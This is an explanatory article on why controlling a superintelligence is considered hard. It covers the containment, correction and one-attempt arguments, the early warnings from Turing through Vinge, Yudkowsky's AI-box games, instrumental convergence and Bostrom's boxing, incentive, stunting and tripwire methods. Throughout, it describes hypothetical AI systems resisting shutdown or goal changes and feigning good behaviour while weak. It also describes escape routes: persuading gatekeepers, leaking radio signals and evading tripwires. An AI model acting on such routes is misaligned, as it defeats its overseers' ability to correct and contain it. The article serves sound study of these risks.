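# Why controlling a superintelligence is considered hard: containment, correction and the argument that humans get only one attempt

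## What the control problem is and how the argument runs

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers want, or at least does them no grave harm. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field that matters, including strategy and persuasion. The argument that this is hard rests on three claims: people could not reliably contain a superintelligence, could not reliably correct it once it was running, and would not get a second attempt after a large enough failure.

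In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play one game. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either. Bostrom thought them too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than a single person. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives a similar definition that mentions economic, scientific and military capacities. This breadth matters for control because a superintelligence could persuade its operators, negotiate,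 write software and plan years ahead, none of which a chess program can do.

None of this requires a conscious machine. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that "supercapability" would be a better word than "superintelligence", since what counts is skill at tasks useful for gaining power. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system makes and carries out plans to bring about, whether or not it has feelings or desires.

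"Control" has a narrow and a wide sense. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the narrow sense in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which holds that systems of any degree of intelligence should remain strictly under human control. In the wide sense, a system only has to act as people would wish. A machine that ran a city's water supply perfectly but ignored every instruction from the mayor would be controlled only in the wide sense. The argument below uses the wide sense.

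### Limiting a system and shaping its goals

Capability control means limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals are. Its best-known form is boxing, which restricts the channels through which the system can affect the world. In a simple version, the system runs on a computer with no network connection and answers typed questions, and a person called the gatekeeper decides whether to release it. Alignment means giving the system goals that agree with what people want. Bostrom calls work on a system's goals "motivation selection". The EA Forum reference entry *Motivation selection method* defines this as influencing what an AI wants to do, as opposed to restricting what it can do.

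A bank faces the same choice with its clerks. It can lock the cash away or hire people who do not steal. The lock works whether or not the clerks are honest, but it also makes serving customers harder. The bank can do without the lock if it hires honest clerks, but then it has to know which clerks are honest. Capability control, like the lock, also gets in the way of useful work. Russell points out that sealing a superintelligent machine behind a firewall and using it only to answer questions means giving up on superintelligent robots.

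Alignment does not make a system less useful, and if it succeeds it should last. Bostrom argues that an agent whose top goal is X will not turn itself into an agent with goal Y if doing so would make X less likely, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. A friendly superintelligence would therefore not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. For the same reason, he argues, a machine whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips would resist any attempt to alter that goal. He limits the point to systems with a clearly identifiable top goal, which people mostly lack.

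Correction falls somewhere between the two approaches. An off switch limits what a machine can do only as long as the machine doesn't interfere with it, so the switch depends on corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or switch it off.

### The argument in six premises

Authors divide the argument in different ways. Laid out in full, it has six premises.

1. People build a system much more capable than themselves.
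2. Its goals may differ from theirs.
3. If its goals differ, it has reason to resist their control.
4. People could not reliably contain it.
5. People could not reliably correct it once it was running.
6. A large enough failure is final, because it leaves nobody able to try again.

Premise 1 rests on developers' incentives and on the lack of any obvious stopping point at the human level. Bales and colleagues note that some leading companies openly aim to build human-level AI, and that developers who succeeded would have strategic and economic reasons to go further. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that machines do not stay at human level for long. In three days, the program went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any person.

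Premise 2 is only that the goals *may* differ. Part of its support is the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so making a machine more intelligent does not by itself make it kinder. The rest comes from how developers build these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central technique, the system tries a task and receives a reward signal, and the training process adjusts it to earn more reward. The designer does not specify how to do the task, so if the reward fails to capture what the designer had in mind, the system can learn the wrong behavior. Bales and colleagues retell a well-known, harmless failure in which designers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points without end, and did not win the race.

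Premise 3 draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This matters a great deal to the argument because it changes the kind of failure that people have to prepare for. An engineer can work out how strong a bridge must be because the wind does not change in response to the bridge's weak points. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares a failure of AI control with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, even though it is not trying to spread. A capable agent with conflicting goals would be trying to spread, and might be better at it than the people trying to stop it.

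On premise 4, a system could escape a box through the technology or through the people handling it. Russell observes that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. Bostrom suggests that a system on an isolated computer, with only a text channel, might persuade its handlers to release it. The word "reliably" matters in this premise because a box that holds most of the time is not good enough if the machine inside can keep looking for a chance to escape.

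Premise 5 extends the worry from containment to correction, because a system with reason to avoid being changed also has reason to interfere with whatever would change it. Premise 6 describes what a failure would do to people, not what the machine is like. If a system permanently disempowered humanity, no laboratory could publish the findings and build a better one. This inability to recover from a failure and try again is called irretrievability. Its practical opposite is a warning shot, a visible but survivable failure that shows people a danger before it becomes fatal. Those who accept premise 6 expect a first critical try, the first time that a system could disempower humanity if it chose to, so that safety depends on its choice.

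Carlsmith's own version also has six steps, but different ones. He argues that by 2070 (1) it will become possible and affordable to build capable systems that plan and that understand what power would do for them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Unlike the version in which humans get only one attempt, his argument leaves open that people could take the damage in step 4 as a warning and fix the problem before step 5.

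Carlsmith assigns each of the six steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true, and multiplies them to get the probability that all six are true. The result can be low even when each step is likely. For example, six steps at 80 percent each give about 26 percent. His estimate in 2021 was roughly 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He calls the original figure highly unstable.

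### Which conclusion needs which premise

People could be safe from a superintelligence if its goals were right, if they could contain it, or if they could correct it before it did serious damage. Any one of these would be enough. People do not need to contain a system with the right goals, and they can get the goals wrong at first if they can always correct the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* explains that the debate is mostly about alignment at the design stage because a system whose values are right and stay stable "does not need to be controlled further".

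| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| The system may become an opponent | 1 to 3 | Goals that match people's own, or that give no reason to resist |
| Boxing cannot be the main safeguard | 1 to 4 | A box that holds |
| The goals must be right when the system starts running | 1 to 5 | Reliable containment, or repair that always comes in time |
| The goals must be right at the first attempt | 1 to 6 | Failures that people survive and can study |

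Premises 5 and 6 are easy to confuse, but premise 5 is about one machine and premise 6 is about the whole project. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that nobody can correct, and it wrecks the laboratory's computers and then stops working. Premise 5 was true of that system, but the failure was not final, because the next team can learn from it.

Premise 3 also matters when people combine several safeguards, because a system with the wrong goals has a reason to attack them. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the goals are wrong, a one in ten chance that the box leaks and a one in ten chance that the off switch fails. If these are independent, all three go wrong together one time in a thousand. But the chances that the box and the switch fail *given that the goals are wrong* could be far higher than one in ten. In the worst case, both safeguards always fail against such a system, and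 the combined risk is one in ten.

### Impossible, difficult, and one attempt only

The claims that control is impossible, that it is difficult, and that it must succeed at the first attempt are distinct, though writers on the subject often conflate them. Squaring a circle with ruler and compass, for example, is impossible however many times one tries. Proving Fermat's last theorem was extremely difficult, but mathematicians could fail at it for more than three centuries without doing any harm. Packing a parachute is fairly easy, but it has to be done right the first time.

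The claims that control is impossible, that it is difficult, and that humans get only one attempt need different evidence. To show that control is impossible, someone would have to rule out every design anyone might ever come up with. Difficulty is a matter of degree and depends on what people currently know. Whether there is only one attempt depends on what happens after a failure, and someone could settle that without knowing how hard control is.

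These three claims also lead to different advice. If control is impossible, the only safe course is never to build the machine. If it is difficult, more time and research should help. If there is only one attempt, research still helps, but people need good grounds for confidence that control will work before they switch the system on, because they cannot learn by trial and error.

The six premises leave open the possibility of controlling a superintelligence. Premises 4 and 5 deny only that containment and correction are *reliable*, so either might still work on a given day, and no premise rules out getting the goals right. Even MIRI, whose position is among the most pessimistic, makes its central claim conditional on present knowledge. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". In an interview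 on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, Bostrom distinguished the problem's difficulty from the number of attempts. "We may only ever get one shot at this", he said. Asked about the prospects of a solution, he replied that the problem looked really difficult, but that nobody would know how difficult until someone had solved it.

Difficulty and having only one attempt are worse together than either is alone, as some arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 30 percent, ten attempts give about a 97 percent chance of success, while one gives 30 percent. Real engineers do better than this because they learn from each failure. But when failures are final, people need every dangerous system to work. If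 *p* is now the chance that each system works, and the systems are independent, the chance that all *n* work is *p*^*n*. A method that is 99 percent safe for each of a hundred such systems leaves about a 37 percent chance that none fails.

People who have only one attempt at something normally make up for it by testing beforehand. But testing can fail to reveal a problem because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. For example, a learner driver practises all summer and passes her test on a dry road. On the first icy morning of winter, she brakes where she always does and slides through a junction. Her examiner made no mistake, but the test didn't cover braking on ice.

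The same thing happens to trained machines, and it can affect what they pursue as well as how skilfully they pursue it. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it. When the researchers moved it to places without monsters, it kept collecting shields although it no longer needed them. Nobody could have told from its behaviour during training whether it was pursuing protection or the shields themselves, because both goals produced the same moves.

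With a superintelligence, the most important shift is in power. People would test the system while it was too weak or too confined to overpower them, then rely on the results once it could. More testing under those early conditions would not remove the difference, just as more lessons on dry roads would not have taught the driver about ice.

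## 1951–2002: the first warnings, and the idea of locking the machine in

The worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, raised it in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?" he said that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people. Even if people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to that of pigs or rats overtaking humanity, but thought it was much closer. If it came at all, he expected it within a thousand years.

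In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing went further and argued that machines would probably soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we should expect them to take control, in the way described in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists this as an argument that machine takeover would quickly follow machine intelligence. But Turing did not explain how the machines would take control, or why people could no longer stop them by turning off the power. Scholars disagree about how seriously he meant the prediction, and Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passage "comic-strip stuff".

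### Wiener: machines too fast to stop

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine could escape human control just by acting faster than people can follow, even if it was no more intelligent than they are. He accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. Similarly, a driver who needs two seconds to react cannot avoid a wall that is one second away, however well he understands cars.

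Wiener's main evidence came from programs that played checkers. Some learned from past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that such machines had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. This was true only in the sense that the programmer could no longer foresee or match the program's moves. He could still turn the computer off.

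Wiener answered that an off switch is no use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he has lost the sense of his body's position. In another example, a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible. Although he can stop production at any time, he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants, before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

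None of these machines resists its owner, so Wiener's argument does not need premise 3, the claim that a machine with different goals has reason to resist control. That makes the argument easier to accept, but it also means that ordinary remedies could work. Because the bottling machine does not try to hide the bottles, the factory owner could solve the problem by counting his stock every Friday or fitting a device that halts the line when the warehouse is full.

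One of Wiener's examples has no such remedy, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. He thought people would probably use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They could not train such a machine on real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity already, so they would have to use war games. If the designers' rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, they would have given the machine the wrong goal, and it might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

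Wiener concluded from such cases that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In the terms used above, safety depends on alignment when correction fails.

Wiener also believed that intelligence and obedience conflict. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but Wiener held that nobody can have both completely. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome must have ended up directing their less intelligent masters. The comparison has a weakness, because the Greek slaves had wishes of their own before they were enslaved and did not want to serve Romans, while a machine gets its goals from the people who build it or from the way they train it. If its goal is to serve, its intelligence makes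 it a better servant. The conflict Wiener described therefore arises only when a machine's goals differ from its owner's.

### Good: a machine docile enough to explain its own control

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, had already proposed giving machines the aim of serving human beings. He predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. People would hand over all problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. In his view, whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the right aim.

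Six years later, Good (1965) gave the idea its famous form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

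Many people who quote this passage leave out the condition, as MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* does. Barrat complains about the omission in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. The shortened quotation makes Good seem to promise that machines will take over the work of inventing and all will be well, but he promises this only if people can control the machine.

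Good's condition assumes part of what someone would have to show, which is that the machine can be controlled. People would ask the machine how to control it only if they did not already know, so they would depend on it to give a true and complete answer, even though that answer would limit what it can do. A machine that reliably does this is already doing what its makers want in a matter of great importance, and that is a large part of what "under control" means.

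Suppose a homeowner suspects that the only locksmith in town is also the local burglar, and she asks him which lock to buy. His advice helps her only if her suspicion is wrong, because a burglar would recommend a lock he can open and sound just as sure as an honest locksmith recommending a good one.

Good's argument is partly defensible, because he asks only that the machine be docile *enough*. A machine that cooperated for one afternoon might explain how to keep it and its successors safely under control for a century. People might not even have to trust the machine if they could check its answer, and checking is often much easier than solving. Someone who cannot finish a hard sudoku can still verify a completed grid in a minute or two.

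However, advice on control is harder to check than a completed sudoku, because a fair test needs an ultraintelligent machine that is really trying to defeat the suggested method. The only such machine available is the one that suggested it.

Control becomes harder if machines design their successors. Good thought that a theory of brain-like circuits would partly explain the first ultraintelligent machine's behavior. But he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. So either the first machine's advice on control must cover designs no person has seen, or each later machine must also be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

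Good later became pessimistic. Barrat quotes a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. His argument is about the people who build the machines, and it leaves open whether a docile machine is possible.

### Vinge: the prisoner who thinks a million times faster

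If people cannot count on the machine to be docile, they might lock it in. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine the machines' results and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, rejected the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), calling confinement "intrinsically impractical".

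Vinge argued against physical barriers with a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that within some years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The physicist Max Tegmark later told a similar but longer prison story.

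The masters, or guards, would experience those years as minutes. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, and a millionth of that is 316 seconds, a little over five minutes. The same conversion gives the other figures in this table.

| Time for the guards | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 5 minutes 16 seconds | 10 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
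| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

Vinge himself guessed that a mind of this kind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

The prisoner gains time to think between events. If a guard pauses for ten seconds before typing a question, the prisoner has had almost four months to prepare for it. The reply seems immediate to the guard, though the prisoner may have drafted it a hundred times. They are like two equally talented chess players, one with a few seconds for each move and the other with several months.

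But thinking faster does not give the prisoner new facts about the outside world. If the guards type to him at 40 words a minute, he receives about 210 words, less than a page, in ten years of his own time. Speed helps in chess, where all the pieces are on the board, but a poker player could think for a century without learning which cards his opponent is holding. An escape would probably require some facts of this kind, such as who has the key and what that person wants.

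He also has no tools, so anything that has to happen outside the house happens at the guards' pace. If his plan requires them to spend six months building something, he waits half a million years of his own time. The few years in Vinge's story are only enough for him to come up with the advice. The escape takes as long as the guards take to act on the advice, and meanwhile they can change their minds, ask a colleague or notice that something is wrong.

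People could also take away the machine's speed advantage by pausing it after every answer. They could study the answer for a month, then start the machine again with the next question, so it would get only as much thinking time as they chose to give it. But pausing makes the machine slow to use, and a rival who does not pause gets results sooner. Vinge made a similar point about Drexler's other proposal, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favor the more dangerous kind.

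So the story supports a narrower conclusion than Vinge drew. A fast prisoner is dangerous if the guards give him plenty of information, let him run without a break and act quickly on what he tells them. These conditions also make him more useful, so guards who want to profit from him will be tempted to allow them.

Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would ever give it a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. Good had made a related point about hardware in 1965. He expected computer pulses to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do an enormous number of things in parallel.

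The dog example both helps and hurts Vinge's case. A superintelligence would think better than people, as well as faster, so it might get much more out of 210 words than a human prisoner could. If a merely fast human could escape, a superintelligence presumably could too. But Vinge offered no evidence that a fast human would escape; he only expected the reader to agree.

### The AI-box experiment

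In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that later became MIRI, tested part of the idea on people. He had been arguing online about whether a superintelligence would be safe on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky believed it would talk its way out. Some of the others replied that nothing it said could make them release it. He offered to play the machine, with only human speed and intelligence, and see whether they let him out.

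Yudkowsky published the rules on his website. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They exchange typed messages, and the gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours. He may resist in any way he likes, including refusing to be persuaded for no reason or dropping out of character. The AI player may not offer him money or any other real-world reward. Tricking him into typing the words of release doesn't count, because he has to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Afterwards the players announce only the result, unless both agree to publish more.

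In his original proposal, Yudkowsky offered to pay the gatekeeper ten dollars for keeping him in. He played the first two games in 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Both men let him out and confirmed it publicly. Other people then offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he reported playing three more games, after checking that these gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the other two. Then he stopped, because he did not like who he became when he started to lose.

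The usual figure of three releases in five games therefore matches Yudkowsky's own account, which is the main evidence for the last three games. He has never published the transcripts.

The games count against the claim that no one would ever open the box, because a single release refutes it. Russell and McFadzean could have won by typing "no" for two hours, but both opened the box. A real system would not need to win three times in five, because even a small chance of release in each conversation would add up over many.

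The five games are very weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent for the true rate. But they all volunteered, and Yudkowsky chose whom to play. The first ones had been confident that they could resist, while the later ones struck him as merely curious. He also decided when to stop, and one more game would have moved the observed rate to either 50 or 67 percent.

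Both low-stakes games ended in release, but only one of the three high-stakes games did. Five games are too few to show whether money made the gatekeepers more resistant. If the three releases were distributed at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would end in release 30 percent of the time.

The secrecy is a more serious weakness than the small numbers. Without the transcripts, nobody else can judge whether what persuaded these gatekeepers would also persuade someone guarding a dangerous machine. Other researchers cannot repeat the conversation with new gatekeepers or find the point at which a player gave way. Studies of persuasion by current AI systems, which use many participants and publish their methods, are better evidence of how persuadable people are.

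The game could also overstate or understate the risk that a real guard would give in. A player knows that nothing terrible will happen if he opens an imaginary box, so he may give in more easily than a real guard would. But Yudkowsky had only human abilities and could offer no real rewards, while a superintelligence would be better at persuasion, might have a cure for the guard's sick child, and could keep trying for years.

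Finally, the games tested only a box that one person could open alone. A laboratory could require five people to agree before anyone released the machine, or build a box with no means of release. Either precaution would make it harder to win the way Yudkowsky did, but would not stop the escape Vinge described, in which the keepers free the machine by following its advice, without ever deciding to release it.

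## 2008–2014: why a contained system might wait, and why Bostrom expected one chance

Neither Vinge's story of a prisoner nor the AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played a confined machine, explains why a real machine would want to get out. Between 2008 and 2014, Nick Bostrom and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an explanation that doesn't require the machine to feel fear, hatred or ambition. It also gave Bostrom reason to expect that a machine with the wrong goals would behave well while it was weak.

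### From playing chess to resisting the off switch

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that machines with harmless goals can still do harm. His example was a chess-playing robot. He claimed that, unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference presentation, gives the reasoning.

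1. The robot picks whichever actions it expects to lead to the most good chess. It makes no difference whether its engineers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else.
2. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess. Actions that let this happen therefore score very badly, and actions that prevent it score better.
3. If someone changes the robot's goal, it will probably play less chess. The robot therefore has a reason to protect its goal.
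4. A better algorithm would improve every game the robot ever plays, so it has a reason to improve itself. If its builders lock it out of its own code, the lock is one more problem to solve on the way to better chess.
5. More computing power and energy would also help. Nothing in the goal tells the robot to care whom it takes them from.

The robot values its power supply because it needs power to achieve its goal, whether or not it enjoys being on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, illustrates the third step with a robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

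Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He allowed for some exceptions. For example, a system might give itself a taste for revenge and let its rivals see the change, so that they would be afraid to attack it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis, which he called instrumental convergence. He listed five intermediate goals that would help with a wide range of final goals and situations: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

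The thesis lets people predict something about a machine's behavior without knowing its final goals. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes, Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. But the prediction covers only what the machine would try to obtain, and Bostrom warned that it might do so in ways no person would think of.

### The objection that machines have no drive to dominate

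The chess robot's behavior sounds like that of a power-hungry person, and some scientists think the whole argument rests on this resemblance. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, and domination is only one possible end. Humans often have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligence alone does not create it.

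Bostrom agreed with most of this. His 2012 paper opens by warning against attributing human passions to machines, and he wrote that an artificial mind need not care at all about rivalry, reputation or loyalty to a group. But he replied that a machine could resist people without any such passion. A postman who shuts a gate on a barking dog does it to deliver the letters, not to rule over dogs. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the simple example of a robot that wants to play good chess. It should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off.

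This reply answers the objection about motives, but it doesn't show that the robot would take over the world. A weak robot's best way to avoid being switched off may be to play enjoyable chess and never annoy its owner. Bostrom supplied the step from there to a takeover. People might switch the machine off, and they control resources that it could use. Whether the machine would benefit from acting against them depends on how likely it is to succeed.

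LeCun's more recent position brings the two sides closer. In August 2025, he argued that developers should hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. He saw these guardrails as the equivalent of instincts in animals. This fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as something present unless explicitly counteracted, but the two men disagree about how hard drives are to counteract. LeCun treats it as a matter of sound design, while Omohundro expected an intelligent machine to work around barriers between it and its goal.

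### Which goals give a machine a reason to resist

The reply to Pinker and LeCun works for the chess robot because of its particular goal. Bostrom acknowledged one condition, that the goal must extend some way into the future. A machine whose only goal is to make the best move in the next ten seconds gains nothing from surviving longer than that.

The goal must also concern the world outside the task. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the possibilities its designers told it to search. An ordinary chess program compares legal moves. Pulling the plug is not a legal move, and neither is stopping someone from pulling it, so the program never evaluates either one. Running it on a computer a thousand times faster would only let it look further ahead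 on the board.

This is a good objection to calling ordinary chess programs dangerous, but it does not apply to Omohundro's robot, which by his definition chooses among actions in the world. Such a robot can take its plug into account like any other fact. Whether the objection applies to a real system therefore depends on how much of the world the system plans about, and one used to run a business or a laboratory has to plan about a great deal.

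Even a modest goal may be unsafe if it concerns the outside world. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still be slightly unsure that it had counted correctly or that every clip met the specifications. It could check again, then build better instruments and check once more. If nothing else is worth doing and checking has no downside for it, it never has a reason to stop.

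Whether the machine keeps checking its work depends on the penalty it assigns to each check. Suppose success is worth 1 to the machine, it initially estimates a 1 percent chance that it has failed, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is worth 0.009 and the second 0.0009. If the penalty is 0.001 per check, the machine checks once and stops. So a machine with a small goal and a real penalty for effort or side effects can be quite harmless. But its designers have to make it penalize the right things. If it penalizes using electricity but not using other people's steel, the penalty limits only its electricity use.

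Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, also considered a machine that stops looking for plans once it finds one with at least a 95 percent chance of success. He pointed out that the first such plan it finds might be an extreme one, since a plan that is almost certain to work also meets that threshold. The machine has no preference between the extreme plan and a sensible one.

Resistance therefore follows from some goals, but not all. The goal has to concern the future and the outside world, and further gains have to outweigh the costs in the machine's calculations. Such goals are common among the things people would pay a machine to do.

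### Four ways to limit a machine

If developers cannot be sure they have avoided such goals, they may try to limit what the machine can do. Bostrom sorted these methods of capability control into boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

Bostrom divided boxing into physical containment, which stops the machine from acting on the world except through chosen channels, and informational containment, which restricts what it can communicate through those channels. He thought physical containment was easy to set up, worked with most designs, combined well with other methods and was unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened anyway. Its weakness is that builders may overlook a way out. For example, a machine with no robotic arms might still be able to send radio signals through the activity of its own circuits. A metal mesh would block the signals, but only if the builders thought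 to install one. The weakness of informational containment is the gatekeeper, whom a skilled persuader might win over.

Incentives make cooperation the better option for the system. Bostrom compared a superintelligence with a rich charitable foundation, which obeys the law because the authorities could fine it or close it down if it didn't. The comparison fails if the machine becomes stronger than the authorities, because it could then ignore the fine.

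People might instead reward the machine for cooperating. Bostrom described secret strings of numbers, "cryptographic reward tokens", that designers would build the machine to value. They would then hand the tokens over one at a time. The first token would bring 99 percent of all the satisfaction the machine could ever have, the next would bring 99 percent of the remainder, and so on. The machine would have so little to gain after the next token that a long plot would not be worth even a slightly higher risk of losing that token. If rebellion always carried at least a 2 percent risk of losing it and cooperation less than 1 percent, the machine would cooperate.

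The scheme works only if the designers have already made the machine want tokens, so it depends heavily on alignment. Bostrom found other problems with it. The machine may not trust its operators to hand over the tokens, since people fall ill, change their minds and revise their requirements. If it judges that relying on them is riskier than seizing the tokens, it has a reason to seize them. The operators must also be able to judge whether the machine's work has earned them.

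Stunting means limiting a machine's speed, memory or information. Bostrom thought this posed a dilemma, because a machine stunted too little may be intelligent enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just another unintelligent piece of software. He also doubted that withholding information would keep a superintelligence ignorant. If it had read only about peptide chemistry, it might still work out much about the instruments chemists use, the factories that make them and the kind of minds that planned the experiments. Such inferences are plausible for general facts about human science but much less so for the local facts that Vinge's prisoner also lacked, and Bostrom offered no evidence of how much a machine could infer.

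Tripwires are tests that shut the machine down when they detect something suspicious. They might monitor its behavior, abilities or internal processes. Developers could also lay a trap, such as a fake internet connection wired to a shutdown switch. Bostrom recommended tripwires during development, but doubted they would contain a full superintelligence, which might evade any test people could devise. Some neural networks are also too opaque for anyone to read plans in them. Tripwires also protect people only if developers take the alarms seriously. If developers make a small change and restart the machine after each alarm, they may end up with a machine that has the same aims but no longer sets off the alarm.

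Even when these methods work, they mostly just delay the problem. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving people a way to use its full abilities safely, and that someone less careful could then build an unrestrained one. The delay is still useful if people use it to find a better solution.

### The box that lets nothing out

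In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, considered confining AI systems to a simulated world from which nothing leaks into ours. He concluded that a completely leakproof system would be pointless, because a machine has to affect people somehow to be of any use or interest to them. At the very least they must be able to observe it, which lets information out.

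Bostrom drew the same conclusion about scientists who hope to study an isolated superintelligence without communicating with it. If they measure its power consumption, or examine its memory after shutdown, it has a channel to them. A machine that expects this could choose what they see. For example, it might break down in an interesting way so that they would want to repair it and turn it back on.

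Despite this dilemma, some boxes are safer than others. A hospital can't isolate an infectious patient so completely that no nurse ever enters the room, but a mask and a closed door still prevent many infections. Similarly, people can let a little information out of the box and inspect it carefully. But the information that makes the machine useful can also be dangerous. If the developers want a cure for a disease, they have to read the machine's recipe and make the drug, and then the machine has affected the world through them.

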